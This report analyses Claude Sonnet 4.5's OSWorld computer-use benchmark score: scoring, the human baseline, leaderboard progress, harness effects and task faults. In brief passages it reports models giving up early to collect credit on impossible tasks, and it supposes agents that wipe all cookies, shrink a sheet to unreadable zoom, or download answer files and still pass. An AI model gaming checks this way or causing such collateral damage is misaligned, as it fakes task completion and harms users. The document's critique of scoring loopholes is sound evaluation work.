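# Claude Sonnet 4.5's 61.4% score on the OSWorld computer-use benchmark (September 2025)

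## What Anthropic reported and how OSWorld works

OSWorld is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that test how well AI systems operate a desktop computer. The AI uses ordinary software by looking at screenshots and issuing mouse clicks and keystrokes, which researchers call computer use. A team led from the University of Hong Kong released OSWorld in April 2024. On 29 September 2025 the AI company Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported a success rate of 61.4% on OSWorld, compared with 42.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, released four months earlier. Anthropic called the new model "the best model at using computers". According to the announcement's methodology note, the company used OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of the benchmark from July 2025, allowed up to 100 actions per task and averaged four runs.

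Sonnet 4.5 is a general-purpose large language model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document released with it, lists its particular strengths as coding, computer use and "agentic" tasks, in which the model runs in a loop and uses tools. It is also a "hybrid reasoning" model, so users can switch between a fast default mode and an extended thinking mode, in which the model writes out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. The note on OSWorld does not specify which mode produced the 61.4% score. Press coverage on the day of the release gave little space to computer use. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software*, concentrated on coding and on Anthropic's report that the model had worked alone for 30 hours.

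### One task from start to finish

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, includes a task in which a user wants Amazon's cookies removed. Cookies are small records that websites store in a browser to recognise a visitor.

Before the AI starts a task, software prepares a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) that runs Ubuntu Linux. Each task has a configuration file that specifies a snapshot, or saved state, of the virtual machine. The file can also list documents to download and programs to open. Restoring the snapshot gives every attempt the same starting point. The designers wanted many of these starting points to resemble work in progress, with windows already open, because people tend to ask for help halfway through a job.

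The agent, as Xie and colleagues call an AI acting in this loop, then receives an instruction in everyday language. In their paper, it is a request to help "clean up my computer" by getting rid of any cookies Amazon has saved. Another version in the paper says "tracking things" instead of cookies, so the agent must first work out what the user means. It also receives a screenshot of the whole desktop, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels by default. In some of the 2024 experiments it also received the accessibility tree, a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen that exists mainly for assistive software such as screen readers.

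The agent replies with a short piece of Python code that uses pyautogui, a library for controlling the mouse and keyboard. For the cookie task, a sensible first action would be `pyautogui.hotkey('ctrl', 'shift', 'delete')`, Chrome's shortcut for clearing browsing data. The virtual machine runs the code, and the agent gets a new screenshot showing the resulting window. It might then press a button with `pyautogui.click(1120, 760)`, where the numbers are the button's pixel coordinates. Early models struggled most with choosing coordinates. Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts, mostly to see where OpenAI's GPT-4V went wrong, and found that more than 75% involved inaccurate clicks, often after a good plan.

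The loop continues until the agent outputs DONE to mark the task finished or FAIL to mark it impossible. The attempt also ends if the agent reaches its step limit, which was 15 actions in the 2024 paper and 100 in Anthropic's test. The agent can output WAIT to give a slow program time to catch up.

An evaluation script written for the task then scores the result. It fetches the browser's cookie data from the machine and calls a function, `is_cookie_deleted`, to check that the cookies for `.amazon.com` are gone. For a spreadsheet task, the script compares the finished file with a reference copy, and for an email task, it reads the recipient field of the open message window. The original benchmark has 134 such evaluation functions. Writing and examining each task's check took a graduate student about two hours.

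### How the score adds up

Formally, Xie and colleagues treat a task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions by an agent that sees only part of its situation. The machine is in some state *s*. The agent sees an observation *o* (the instruction and the screenshot), picks an action *a*, and the machine moves to a new state. At the end a reward function assigns a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the benchmark score is the plain average over *N* tasks:

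success rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N) / N

*N*, the number of tasks, is 369, or 361 if testers leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. The benchmark's official site, *OSWorld*, allows this because network problems often break the setup of those tasks. On 361 tasks, 61.4% is equivalent to full credit on about 222 tasks per run, and Sonnet 4's 42.2% to full credit on about 152.

Some scripts give partial credit for partly correct work, so the score is more accurately described as "tasks' worth of credit." In the 2024 results, for example, Meta's Llama-3-70B averaged 0.39% on the 47 tasks in LibreOffice Impress, a presentation program, where a single full success would have brought 2.13%. The July 2025 repair extended the use of partial credit. XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, reports in its post *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) that a check comparing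 text documents now returns a grade from 0 to 1 instead of pass or fail.

Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the benchmark task by task, points out that a model loses no points for reaching the final state through an unexpected series of actions. Unusual but valid solutions therefore get credit, whereas earlier benchmarks often marked them wrong. But the scoring can miss collateral damage. The cookie script, at least in the simplified version printed in the paper, checks only Amazon's domain, so an agent that deleted every website's cookies and logged the user out everywhere would still get full marks. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that their scripts check whether the agent did the job and do little to detect needless harm along the way.

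Thirty of the 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. They ask for features that an application has dropped or never had, and most of the requests came from real users who believed the feature existed. A model gets credit for these tasks only if it outputs FAIL. This matters when interpreting low scores, because a model that answered FAIL to every task would score 8.1%. Xie and colleagues noticed that some models gave up easily and got credit that way, even though the prompt told them to try their best first.

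### The tasks and the 2024 starting point

Nine computer science students, who also co-wrote the paper, spent about 1,800 hours building the benchmark. They took ideas from forums, video tutorials, how-to sites and software manuals, and adapted 84 tasks from older benchmarks. Of the 369 tasks, 268 involve a single program or the operating system. The other 101, or 27.4%, involve several programs. One requires making an animated GIF from a few seconds of a video, using both a media player and an image editor. Good examples of multi-program tasks were scarce online, so the team invented many of them.

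The table below shows the benchmark's make-up and the 2024 success rates of the best AI system and the human testers.

| Program | Tasks | Of which impossible | GPT-4, 2024 | Students, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several programs together | 101 | 1 | 2.97% | 73.27% |
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 47 | 1 | 0.00% | 61.70% |
| LibreOffice Impress (presentations) | 47 | 0 | 6.77% | 80.85% |
| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | 26.09% | 78.26% |
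| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 | 23.08% | 73.08% |
| Operating system (files, terminal, settings) | 24 | 5 | 20.83% | 75.00% |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 23 | 1 | 4.35% | 73.91% |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 | 30.43% | 73.91% |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 | 23.53% | 70.59% |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | 26.67% | 46.67% |
| All tasks | 369 | 30 | 12.24% | 72.36% |

GPT-4's 12.24% was the best result in the paper, and it is the usual starting point for accounts of progress on OSWorld. It somewhat overstates how well models of the time could use a computer, because GPT-4 saw no screenshots and worked from the accessibility tree, a text listing that included the coordinates of each button. With screenshots alone, which is closest to how a person sees a computer, the best model reached 5.80%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 2.42%. Both figures are below the 8.1% a model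 would score by answering FAIL every time. No system in the paper scored above 7.56% on the tasks that span several programs.

### The human baseline

People completed 72.36% of the tasks in the 2024 paper, and most readers compare Claude's 61.4% with that figure. Xie and colleagues recruited computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or programs before. The students attempted every task, and the researchers recorded how long each took and whether the result was correct. The median time was 111.94 seconds, though some tasks took 15 minutes or more. The 72.36% success rate corresponds to 267 successes and 102 failures.

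For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark limited to websites. The median time was 35.38 seconds and the success rate was 88%. OSWorld was hard by the standards of its day, but its tasks are short. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduced its successor, which consists of workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

Xie and colleagues stress that the human results were consistent across five broad groups of tasks (operating system, office, everyday programs, professional programs, and several programs together). The students completed between 70.51% and 75.00% of the tasks in each group, while the models' scores varied widely from one group to the next. The students' results varied more in the finer breakdown, where they completed 38 of 47 presentation tasks but only 7 of 15 email tasks. The email figure may not mean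 much because it rests on so few tasks.

Success varied more with the time a task took. The students succeeded on 84.91% of tasks that took under a minute, 81.08% of those that took one to three minutes, and 49.57% of those that took longer. These rates imply that 58 of the 102 failures were among the 115 slowest tasks. People who get stuck take longer, so the figures can't show that length itself caused the failures.

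Nobody knows in detail what caused the students' errors. Epoch AI notes that the OSWorld paper doesn't analyze them, and suspects a mixture of ambiguous instructions, broken tasks, and students who weren't motivated enough to finish difficult tasks. It also suspects that many of the long completion times came from people learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. That is plausible, but the students' success rate in GIMP was about average, so unfamiliarity may have slowed them down more than it caused errors. Xie and colleagues mention careless slips in repetitive work like copying, pasting and batch-editing spreadsheets.

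A person who edits images or manages spreadsheets for a living would presumably do better in those programs than a student opening them for the first time, so 72.36% is not an expert score. It is also not the highest score possible. Before release, two authors who had not written a given task tried to complete it, and the team revised tasks that were unclear or unworkable, so a careful person could probably finish many of the 102 failed tasks. AI systems have since scored well above 72.36% on the repaired version. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results dated August 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top entry at 90.2%.

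The students' test also differed slightly from Anthropic's, because they worked on the original tasks and Anthropic used the version that XLANG Lab later repaired. When XLANG Lab published the repaired version, it kept the human figure of about 72% from the first study. There appears to be no published human success rate for the repaired tasks, although people have worked through OSWorld again for other purposes. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compiled human action sequences for all 369 tasks, a month before the repair, to study how many steps agents waste. *Work2Skill* (2026) collected human demonstrations on 286 of the repaired tasks, from which agents could learn reusable skills.

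The 11-point gap between Sonnet 4.5 and the human baseline therefore comes from testing the model on one version of OSWorld and people on another. Vague instructions or faulty scripts that XLANG Lab later fixed probably caused some of the students' failures. If so, the same students would score higher on the repaired tasks, and the gap in September 2025 was wider than the published scores suggest.

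## How large the gain was and how fast scores rose

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, 130 days later. The reported OSWorld score rose by 19.2 points between the two models, from 42.2% to 61.4%. The failure rate fell by a third, from 57.8% to 38.6%, and the gap to the human baseline of 72.36% shrank from about 30 points to 11. The drop in failures is probably the most useful figure for someone who has to redo the tasks a model gets wrong.

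### Whether the gain is real

The 61.4% is an average over four runs on OSWorld-Verified, not the best of four attempts, so it is the score a user could expect from a single try.

Anthropic's statements conflict on which version of OSWorld it used to test Sonnet 4. According to the method note in its Sonnet 4.5 announcement, "all scores reported" used OSWorld-Verified, and that would include Sonnet 4's 42.2%. But according to a chart caption in the later Claude Sonnet 4.6 announcement, scores before Sonnet 4.5 came from the original OSWorld. The conflict matters little because XLANG Lab tested both models on OSWorld-Verified. With 100 steps, it measured 41.4% for Sonnet 4 and 62.9% for Sonnet 4.5, a gain of 21.5 points.

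Sampling error is the other possible problem. A different set of 361 tasks of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. Treating each task as a simple pass or fail, the standard error for a success rate *p* on *N* tasks is

√(p(1 − p) / N) = √(0.614 × 0.386 / 361) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points. The 95% margin is about twice that, so one run of Sonnet 4.5 is accurate to within about 5 points either way, or roughly 56% to 66%. The range for Sonnet 4 is about 37% to 47%, and the two do not overlap. The standard error of the difference is about 3.6 points, which puts the gain at 19 points, give or take 7. That is more than five standard errors from zero.

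This calculation is conservative because both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually easy or hard selection would have moved both scores in the same direction. Scores vary less between runs of the same system. Yutori's copy of the official results gives a standard deviation of 1.5 points for one system that XLANG Lab's records show running ten times. A 19-point gain is too large to plausibly be due to chance, though the one- or two-point leads between many neighbours on the leaderboard easily could be.

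### What longer runs added

On the benchmark's official site, Xie and colleagues describe their results as coming from uniform settings, which makes them better suited to comparing models than scores from several companies. The team tested three generations of Claude Sonnet with three step budgets, or limits on actions per task. Yutori's copy lists these success rates:

| Model | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Date of results |
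|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% | 28 July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | 28 July 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% | 31 October 2025 |

The two older models improved when the step limit rose from 15 to 50 and then levelled off, while Sonnet 4.5 gained another 4.8 points between 50 and 100. Its lead over Sonnet 4 therefore grew with the limit, from 11.7 points at 15 steps to 14.2 at 50 and 21.5 at 100. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well with 15 steps as Sonnet 4 did with 50 or 100, so it was both quicker on easy tasks and better at using extra steps on hard ones.

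Each score in the table comes from a single run, and the runs took place three months apart. If these models vary between runs by about 1.5 points, two single runs of the same model would typically differ by about 2 points by chance. Sonnet 4's apparent decline from 43.9% to 41.4% could easily be noise. Sonnet 4.5's rise from 58.1% to 62.9% is less likely to be noise, though a few repeat runs would be the best way to check.

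Extra steps help only if a model is still making progress when it reaches the old limit. For example, it has to notice and undo a wrong click instead of repeating it. Sonnet 4.5 may do this better than Sonnet 4, but success rates alone can't confirm it. Weaker models can also benefit from longer runs. OpenAI's o3 rose from 9.1% to 17.2% to 23.0% over the same three step limits, though it still finished far behind Sonnet 4.

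### Who held the lead

Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4 had "held the lead" four months earlier. This is plausible among single models, since XLANG Lab still ranked Sonnet 4 first among general-purpose models in its July 2025 results, at 43.9%. By then, agent frameworks, which wrap one or more models in extra planning, coding or selection steps, were well ahead. Three that used o3 scored between 53.1% and 60.8%. The verified results begin in July, so they can't show whether a framework already led in May.

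CoAct-1 scored highest of the three, with 60.76% in early August. Sonnet 4.5 raised that record by 0.6 points, or about two tasks. The 19-point jump was in what a single model could do without such a framework.

*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three parts. An Orchestrator, which runs on o3, looks at the screen and breaks the user's request into subtasks. It gives each subtask to either a Programmer, which writes and runs Python or Bash scripts, or a GUI Operator, which uses the mouse and keyboard. The Programmer runs on OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and can revise a script for up to 20 rounds. The GUI Operator runs on a model OpenAI trained for computer use and can take up to 25 actions per subtask. Another model then summarises the work for the Orchestrator, which looks at a new screenshot and decides what to do next.

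Code is useful because many desktop chores take a long series of clicks but only a few lines of script. Song and colleagues give the example of finding every image in nested folders, resizing them and compressing the result. One misplaced click can spoil the job if it is done on screen. Other tasks, such as changing a setting in a program's menus, are easier to do on screen.

Song and colleagues also tested the two methods separately. The system completed 35.73% of tasks with code alone, 50.68% with clicking alone, and 60.76% with both, so code added about 10 points. Planning seems to have added more. The clicking model scored 31.38% when it worked by itself with a 100-step limit, and replacing o3 with o4-mini as the Orchestrator cut the full system's score to 43.43%.

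In XLANG Lab's tests, Sonnet 4.5 matched CoAct-1's score working only from screenshots, without a separate way to run code or a second model to plan for it.

### Best of ten

Sonnet 4.5's lead was brief. The official results list GTA1, a framework running on OpenAI's GPT-5, at 63.4% in an entry dated 3 October 2025, and Agent S3, built by the company Simular, at 69.9% in one dated the next day.

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Agent S3 reached its score. Like CoAct-1, Agent S3 can switch between clicking and code, but one agent makes all the decisions without a separate planner. Running on GPT-5, it averaged 62.6% over ten runs. This is the figure to compare with Sonnet 4.5's 61.4%, since both are for a single attempt at each task.

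The other 7.3 points came from best-of-N selection, in which a system attempts a task N times (here, 10) and submits the attempt that looks best. This helps because an agent that fails a task once may succeed on another try. The hard part is recognising the successful attempt without seeing the benchmark's own check.

Agent S3's selection method, Behavior Judge, compares the screenshots before and after every action and records what changed. For a click, it marks the exact spot and zooms in on it afterwards, which helps to catch cases where the agent missed a button, such as Save, but carried on as if it had pressed it. The notes from each attempt form a short account of what the agent did, and a model reads all ten accounts side by side and picks one. In a test with the smaller GPT-5 Mini, comparing the accounts this way raised the success rate from 49.8% to 60.2%, while a judge that rated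 each attempt separately reached only 50.4%.

Selection can only help when some attempts succeed and others fail. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found 159 tasks where this happened across ten attempts, and the judge chose a success on 78.4% of them. The method is also expensive. An attempt cost $0.72 on average and took about 15 minutes, so ten attempts cost $7.20 before judging. It also requires ten identical copies of the computer, which is simple in a virtual machine but awkward when the task involves sending an email or placing an order.

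### Passing the human baseline

When AI passed 72.36% depends on who ran the test and whether frameworks count. According to Steel.dev's OSWorld leaderboard, a list of published scores, TheAGI Company reported 76.26% in October 2025 for OSAgent, which it had trained partly on OSWorld's virtual machines. In XLANG Lab's own tests, Agent S3 was the first to pass 72.36%, reaching 72.6% on 11 December 2025 by choosing among five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

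In companies' own tests, single models first passed the baseline in February 2026. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, followed by 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose system card is dated 17 February. Sonnet 4.6 beat the baseline by the equivalent of half a task, but scored 72.1%, just below the baseline, when XLANG Lab tested it in March. In XLANG Lab's results, single models first passed the baseline on 20 April, when Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 73.1% and Holo3, a specialised computer-use model from H Company, scored 80.4%.

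The table follows some of the main results on OSWorld-Verified.

| Date | System | Type | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | CoAct-1 | Framework | 60.8% | XLANG Lab |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Single model | 61.4% | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Agent S3, best of 10 | Framework | 69.9% | XLANG Lab |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Single model | 66.3% | Anthropic |
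| December 2025 | Agent S3, two models, best of 10 | Framework | 72.6% | XLANG Lab |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Single model | 72.7% | Anthropic |
| April 2026 | Holo3 | Single model | 80.4% | XLANG Lab |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework | 83.6% | XLANG Lab |
| July 2026 | Intelligence Indeed Agent | Framework | 90.2% | XLANG Lab |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Single model | 86.0% | XLANG Lab |

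The best framework led the best single model by 17 points in XLANG Lab's tests in the summer of 2025, and by about 4 points a year later. Much smaller models also caught up with Sonnet 4.5. *SCALECUA* (2026) describes a training method that raised the score of a nine-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 from 41.8%, near Sonnet 4's level, to 68.7%. The paper gives Sonnet 4.5's score as 62.9%, the same figure as in XLANG Lab's run.

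By mid-2026 the leading companies' scores had moved closer together. A June table from R&D World (2026) lists Fable 5 at 85.0%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 83.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. In October, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max had the highest single-model score on Steel.dev's list, at 86.1%.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published an OSWorld-Verified score for its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies had moved on to OSWorld 2.0, the successor with much longer tasks. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*) and reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task.

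That number is unrelated to the 72.6% that Agent S3 reached on the older benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0 checks each task at about 27 points on average and allows 500 steps by default. Epoch AI also says the benchmark's leaderboard gives both a partial score and the share of tasks completed in full. Vellum, relaying Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1, lists 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it.

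### Compared with a straight line

Claude's OSWorld score rose by an average of 4.4 points a month between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. TechFinitive's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets much better at office jobs* reports that Anthropic's first computer-use model scored 14.9% in October 2024, so Claude's scores had been climbing by about 4 points a month for nearly a year. In September 2025, it would therefore have seemed reasonable to expect a similar rate to continue.

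If the line is extended, it crosses the human baseline on about 12 December 2025, one day after Agent S3 did so in XLANG Lab's tests. The close match is partly a coincidence, because the line was drawn through single-model scores, while Agent S3 needed two companies' models and ten attempts per task. Single models reached the baseline about two months after the line did. The line reaches 100% in mid-June 2026, when Fable 5 was at 85.0%. From September 2025 to August 2026, the best Claude score rose by an average of 2.4 points a month, a little over half the earlier rate.

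The slowdown largely disappears if one counts failures instead. Failures fell by a third in the 130 days between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The last column below shows what scores would have been if failures had kept falling by a third every 130 days.

| Date | Single-model score | Straight line | Failures falling by a third every 130 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2026 | 72.5% (Sonnet 4.6) | 82% | 75% |
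| 20 April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 91% | 79% |
| 1 August 2026 | 86.0% (Fable 5) | 107% | 85% |

The second projection stays close to the actual scores throughout, while the straight line ends at 107%. But it is easier to choose the right curve after seeing the results. In September 2025, the main reason to prefer the second projection was that a success rate can't exceed 100%, but two scores were not enough to establish a steady rate of decline. Companies also changed their harnesses (the prompts, tools and limits used to run a model on the test machine) during this period, so some of the later rise may not come from better models.

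## What the score measures and where the benchmark misleads

XLANG Lab released a repaired version of OSWorld two months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, after users of the original had reported more than 300 problems. The faults that the repair fixed, and those it left or introduced, affect how well a score like 61.4% measures a model's ability to use a computer.

### The July 2025 repair

About ten people worked on the repair for roughly two months. Many of the reports came from companies that build or test computer-use agents, including OpenAI, ByteDance, Moonshot AI and Anthropic. The benchmark's designers had spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the 2024 release, and XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes far more work than it had imagined.

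Some tasks that worked in 2024 later broke. Speedtest.net removed its CSV export of results, which one task depended on. Other sites blocked the test machines or showed them CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep out automated visitors. Booking tasks used dates outside the period open for booking. The team rewrote some checks to use a page's address instead of its underlying code, routed some traffic through proxy servers, and replaced a few heavily protected sites with similar ones.

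The benchmark had other faults from the start. In the image editor GIMP, "resize" could refer to the whole image or to one layer. Some evaluation scripts accepted only one of several correct answers. For example, one task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, which could reasonably include or exclude the blank line between them. The repaired script accepts both. A few supposedly impossible tasks turned out to be possible, such as customising the background in the code editor VS Code, which models managed by installing an extension. Under the old scoring, models got full credit for giving up on these tasks and none for completing them.

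XLANG Lab chose to fix the scripts first and reword instructions only when necessary, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. But Epoch AI found that the July release changed most of the instructions. Both accounts can be right if many edits were small clarifications, such as naming a file format or save folder.

Some scores rose and others fell in the July 2025 rerun. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 36%, up from the 28% Anthropic had reported on the original tasks, while OpenAI's agent Operator fell from 38% in OpenAI's own test to about 31%. The repair doesn't account for all of the change, because the step budgets and harnesses differed too. The companies had not published their full test setups, so XLANG Lab wrote its own versions for Claude and Operator, based partly on the companies' public examples.

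The faults people found are also likely to be a biased sample. A company has much more reason to report a task its model unfairly failed than one it unfairly passed, so the repair probably removed more of the faults that lowered scores than of those that raised them.

### How much of the test is clicking

Epoch AI audited a post-repair version of the benchmark. One author inspected and classified every task, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. The percentages are based on how often the two agreed, so they are estimates that rest on judgement. A task can fall into more than one of the groups below.

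| Finding | Share of tasks | Approximate number out of 361 |
|---|---|---|
| A terminal alone is enough | 15% | 54 |
| Scripts can replace much of the clicking | 30% | 108 |
| Serious errors | 10% | 36 |
| Dependence on live websites | 10% | 36 |
| Instructions changed again after July 2025 | 10% | 36 |

A terminal is a window for typed commands. Some of the terminal tasks explicitly require one, such as a task where the user wants to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. In others, a typed command is just a shortcut. For example, an agent can install a VS Code extension through the menus or by typing a single line.

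The scripting group consists of tasks that a person would normally do on screen. One asks the agent to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would click and drag, but a few lines of Python can edit the file directly and earn the same credit. A model can do this without a special code tool by opening a terminal on the screen and typing. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python packages for handling spreadsheets and data, although its harness included no code-execution tool. The audit didn't measure how often this happens.

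This makes the jump to 61.4% harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 solved about 69 more tasks than Sonnet 4, and the terminal and scripting groups contain about 160. Sonnet 4.5 was also heavily advertised as a coding model, so some of its gain could come from better scripting, as with CoAct-1's separate programmer, rather than better use of windows and menus. The total score doesn't show how much came from each.

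Most OSWorld tasks need fewer than ten actions, according to an analysis cited by Epoch AI that counted the minimum number of clicks, keystrokes and text entries for each task. A typical six-action task is to fill an image's background with green. Only about 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104, is to mark students' multiple-choice tests and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

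Epoch AI concludes that task length probably explains little of the difference between models. That seems right if length means the fewest steps a task requires, but models often take more. In XLANG Lab's tests, Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when its step limit rose from 15 to 100. That gain is larger than the share of tasks that need over 20 actions. The model probably spent many of the extra steps exploring the interface, checking its work or undoing mistakes on tasks that a practised user could finish quickly.

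Interpreting the instruction can be harder than carrying it out. One task asks the agent to align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the boxes or the text inside them, and on two of the slides several boxes are grouped into one object. One Epoch AI author considered the task too ambiguous to solve. The other correctly guessed that only the text in the top box of each group should be aligned. The two found that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code were less likely to consider such tasks hopeless.

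People in the original study completed 72% of tasks, so ambiguity can explain their failures on at most 28%. Epoch AI reasons from this that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks, but the share could be higher, because people can guess correctly on an ambiguous task.

### Three broken tasks

In one faulty task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user asks the agent to zoom out "a little bit". The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down. An agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes, so this flaw raises scores.

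In one OSWorld task, the user wants to see rental cars available at Boston's Logan airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The scoring script also requires a pick-up and return time of noon, which the user never mentioned. An agent can therefore follow the instruction exactly and still fail, which lowers scores.

The third example is a plain mistake in the answer key. The agent has to export a table and write code to find the "medium price", with the average filled in wherever a price is missing. Epoch AI calculated 25.27, but the reference file contains 24.93. An agent that calculates the price correctly will fail, which also lowers scores.

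Nobody has published a count of how many faults raise scores and how many lower them, but the possible range is easy to calculate. If 10% of tasks are faulty, Sonnet 4.5 solved between 57% and 68% of the sound ones. The lower figure applies if it passed every faulty task, (0.614 − 0.1) / 0.9, and the higher if it failed them all, 0.614 / 0.9.

The gain over Sonnet 4 is more reliable than the score, because a task that both models fail due to a bad answer key, or both pass due to a lax check, doesn't change the difference between their scores. These errors matter more near the top of the scale, where 36 faulty tasks could outnumber the tasks that a strong model really gets wrong.

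### A test that keeps changing

About a tenth of the instructions changed again between the July repair and Epoch AI's audit. Most benchmarks stay fixed once published so that scores from different years can be compared. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, later models will seem to have improved even if they haven't. Epoch AI therefore calls changing a published benchmark highly atypical, though it commends the effort to correct errors.

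Changes to live websites can lower scores. One task asks for the cheapest hotel in New York for two adults next weekend, and its script looks for elements at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's site. A redesign could make the task unsolvable, so models tested before and after it would take different versions of the benchmark.

Many people still call the repaired benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, plain OSWorld, which makes it easy to confuse with the original. On 6 February 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, changing every "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified".

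The later edits that Epoch AI counted would have added about 10 points if every changed task had gone from unsolvable to solved. Claude's best score rose by almost 25 points between September 2025 and August 2026, so even in that extreme case the edits could explain less than half of the rise.

### What a harness change can do

A score also depends on the harness. Anthropic provided an unusually clear example in 2026, when it retested a model it had already released.

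Claude Opus 4.7 originally scored 78.0% on OSWorld-Verified, according to Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.7 Benchmarks Explained*, which draws on Anthropic's system card for that model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May 2026, gives the same Opus 4.7 model a score of 82.8%, after the company made two changes to its harness.

The first change fixed a bug in the zoom tool in Anthropic's harness. The tool lets a model look at part of the screen in more detail, but it had malfunctioned when the model sent several actions in one batch. The second change raised the limit on what the model could write in a single turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). A model that reasons at length before acting can reach a low limit before it has chosen its next click.

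Together, the two changes added 4.8 points, or about 17 tasks, to Opus 4.7's score and removed more than a fifth of its recorded failures. They also reduced the apparent gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scored 83.4%, from 5.4 points to 0.6. Anthropic wrote that it had been underreporting OSWorld performance across its model families.

Settings can affect scores on other benchmarks too. When Anthropic adjusted its settings for CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws in software, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 66.6 to 73.8.

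Even the speed of the test machine can affect the score. LibreOffice sometimes took a minute to open on the cloud machines that XLANG Lab first tried, and one writing task sets its starting point by pressing the down key eight times. If the document hasn't loaded, the cursor ends up in the wrong place before the agent has done anything. The repair made such steps wait for the program and moved testing to a shared cloud service where up to 50 machines run at once.

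XLANG Lab's own run of Sonnet 4.5 came within 1.5 points of Anthropic's result, so Anthropic's harness doesn't seem to have given the model a special advantage. This check is only partial, because both harnesses could have lowered the score, in which case 61.4% understates what the model could do.

### Why the score still means something

Epoch AI found most tasks realistic, such as adding page numbers to a document. The vague instructions are partly realistic too, since an assistant that handles only precise requests would have limited use in an office. An error rate of about 10% is ordinary for an AI benchmark.

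OSWorld tests models on Ubuntu and LibreOffice, which far fewer people use than Windows and Microsoft Office, but this is a smaller problem than it seems. Epoch AI cites research in which training on two operating systems improved a model's results on one of them, which suggests that the skills carry over to some extent. Companies also have a strong incentive to train their models on the most popular programs, so OSWorld may even understate how well a model does on an ordinary office computer.

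A model could cheat by finding the finished file online and downloading it, because the tasks and reference files are public and the test machines have internet access. Epoch AI knew of no case of this, but it judged that there was a medium risk that models had seen benchmark material in training.

By the time Epoch AI wrote its review, the best scores had risen from under 10% to almost 70%, and Epoch accepted that much of the rise reflected better computer use. The known flaws are too small to explain a 60-point rise, though they can easily change the order of models with similar scores. Errors affect about a tenth of the tasks, and the one well-documented harness change moved a score by about 5 points. The strongest remaining doubt is how much of the rise came from typed commands and scripts.

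### What a success rate leaves out

An average over four runs doesn't show whether the model solves the same tasks each time. If Sonnet 4.5 always solved some tasks and never solved the others, it would solve 61.4% of tasks in all four runs. If it had a 61.4% chance of solving each task on any one try, it would solve only about 14% (0.614⁴) in all four.

Sonnet 4.5's true figure must lie between those extremes, and it matters more than the 61.4% score to someone who wants an agent to do a weekly chore. Agents' results vary a good deal from one try to the next, which is why choosing among ten attempts helped Agent S3 so much.

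The score also leaves out cost and time. A task earns the same credit whether the agent finishes in one minute or thirty. Agent S3, for example, was far slower than the students in the original study. Companies can often raise a score by letting the model think for longer. Anthropic reported Opus 4.8's 83.4% at the maximum effort setting and separately charted how scores varied with effort and tokens used. Users who choose a cheaper setting probably won't get the same performance.

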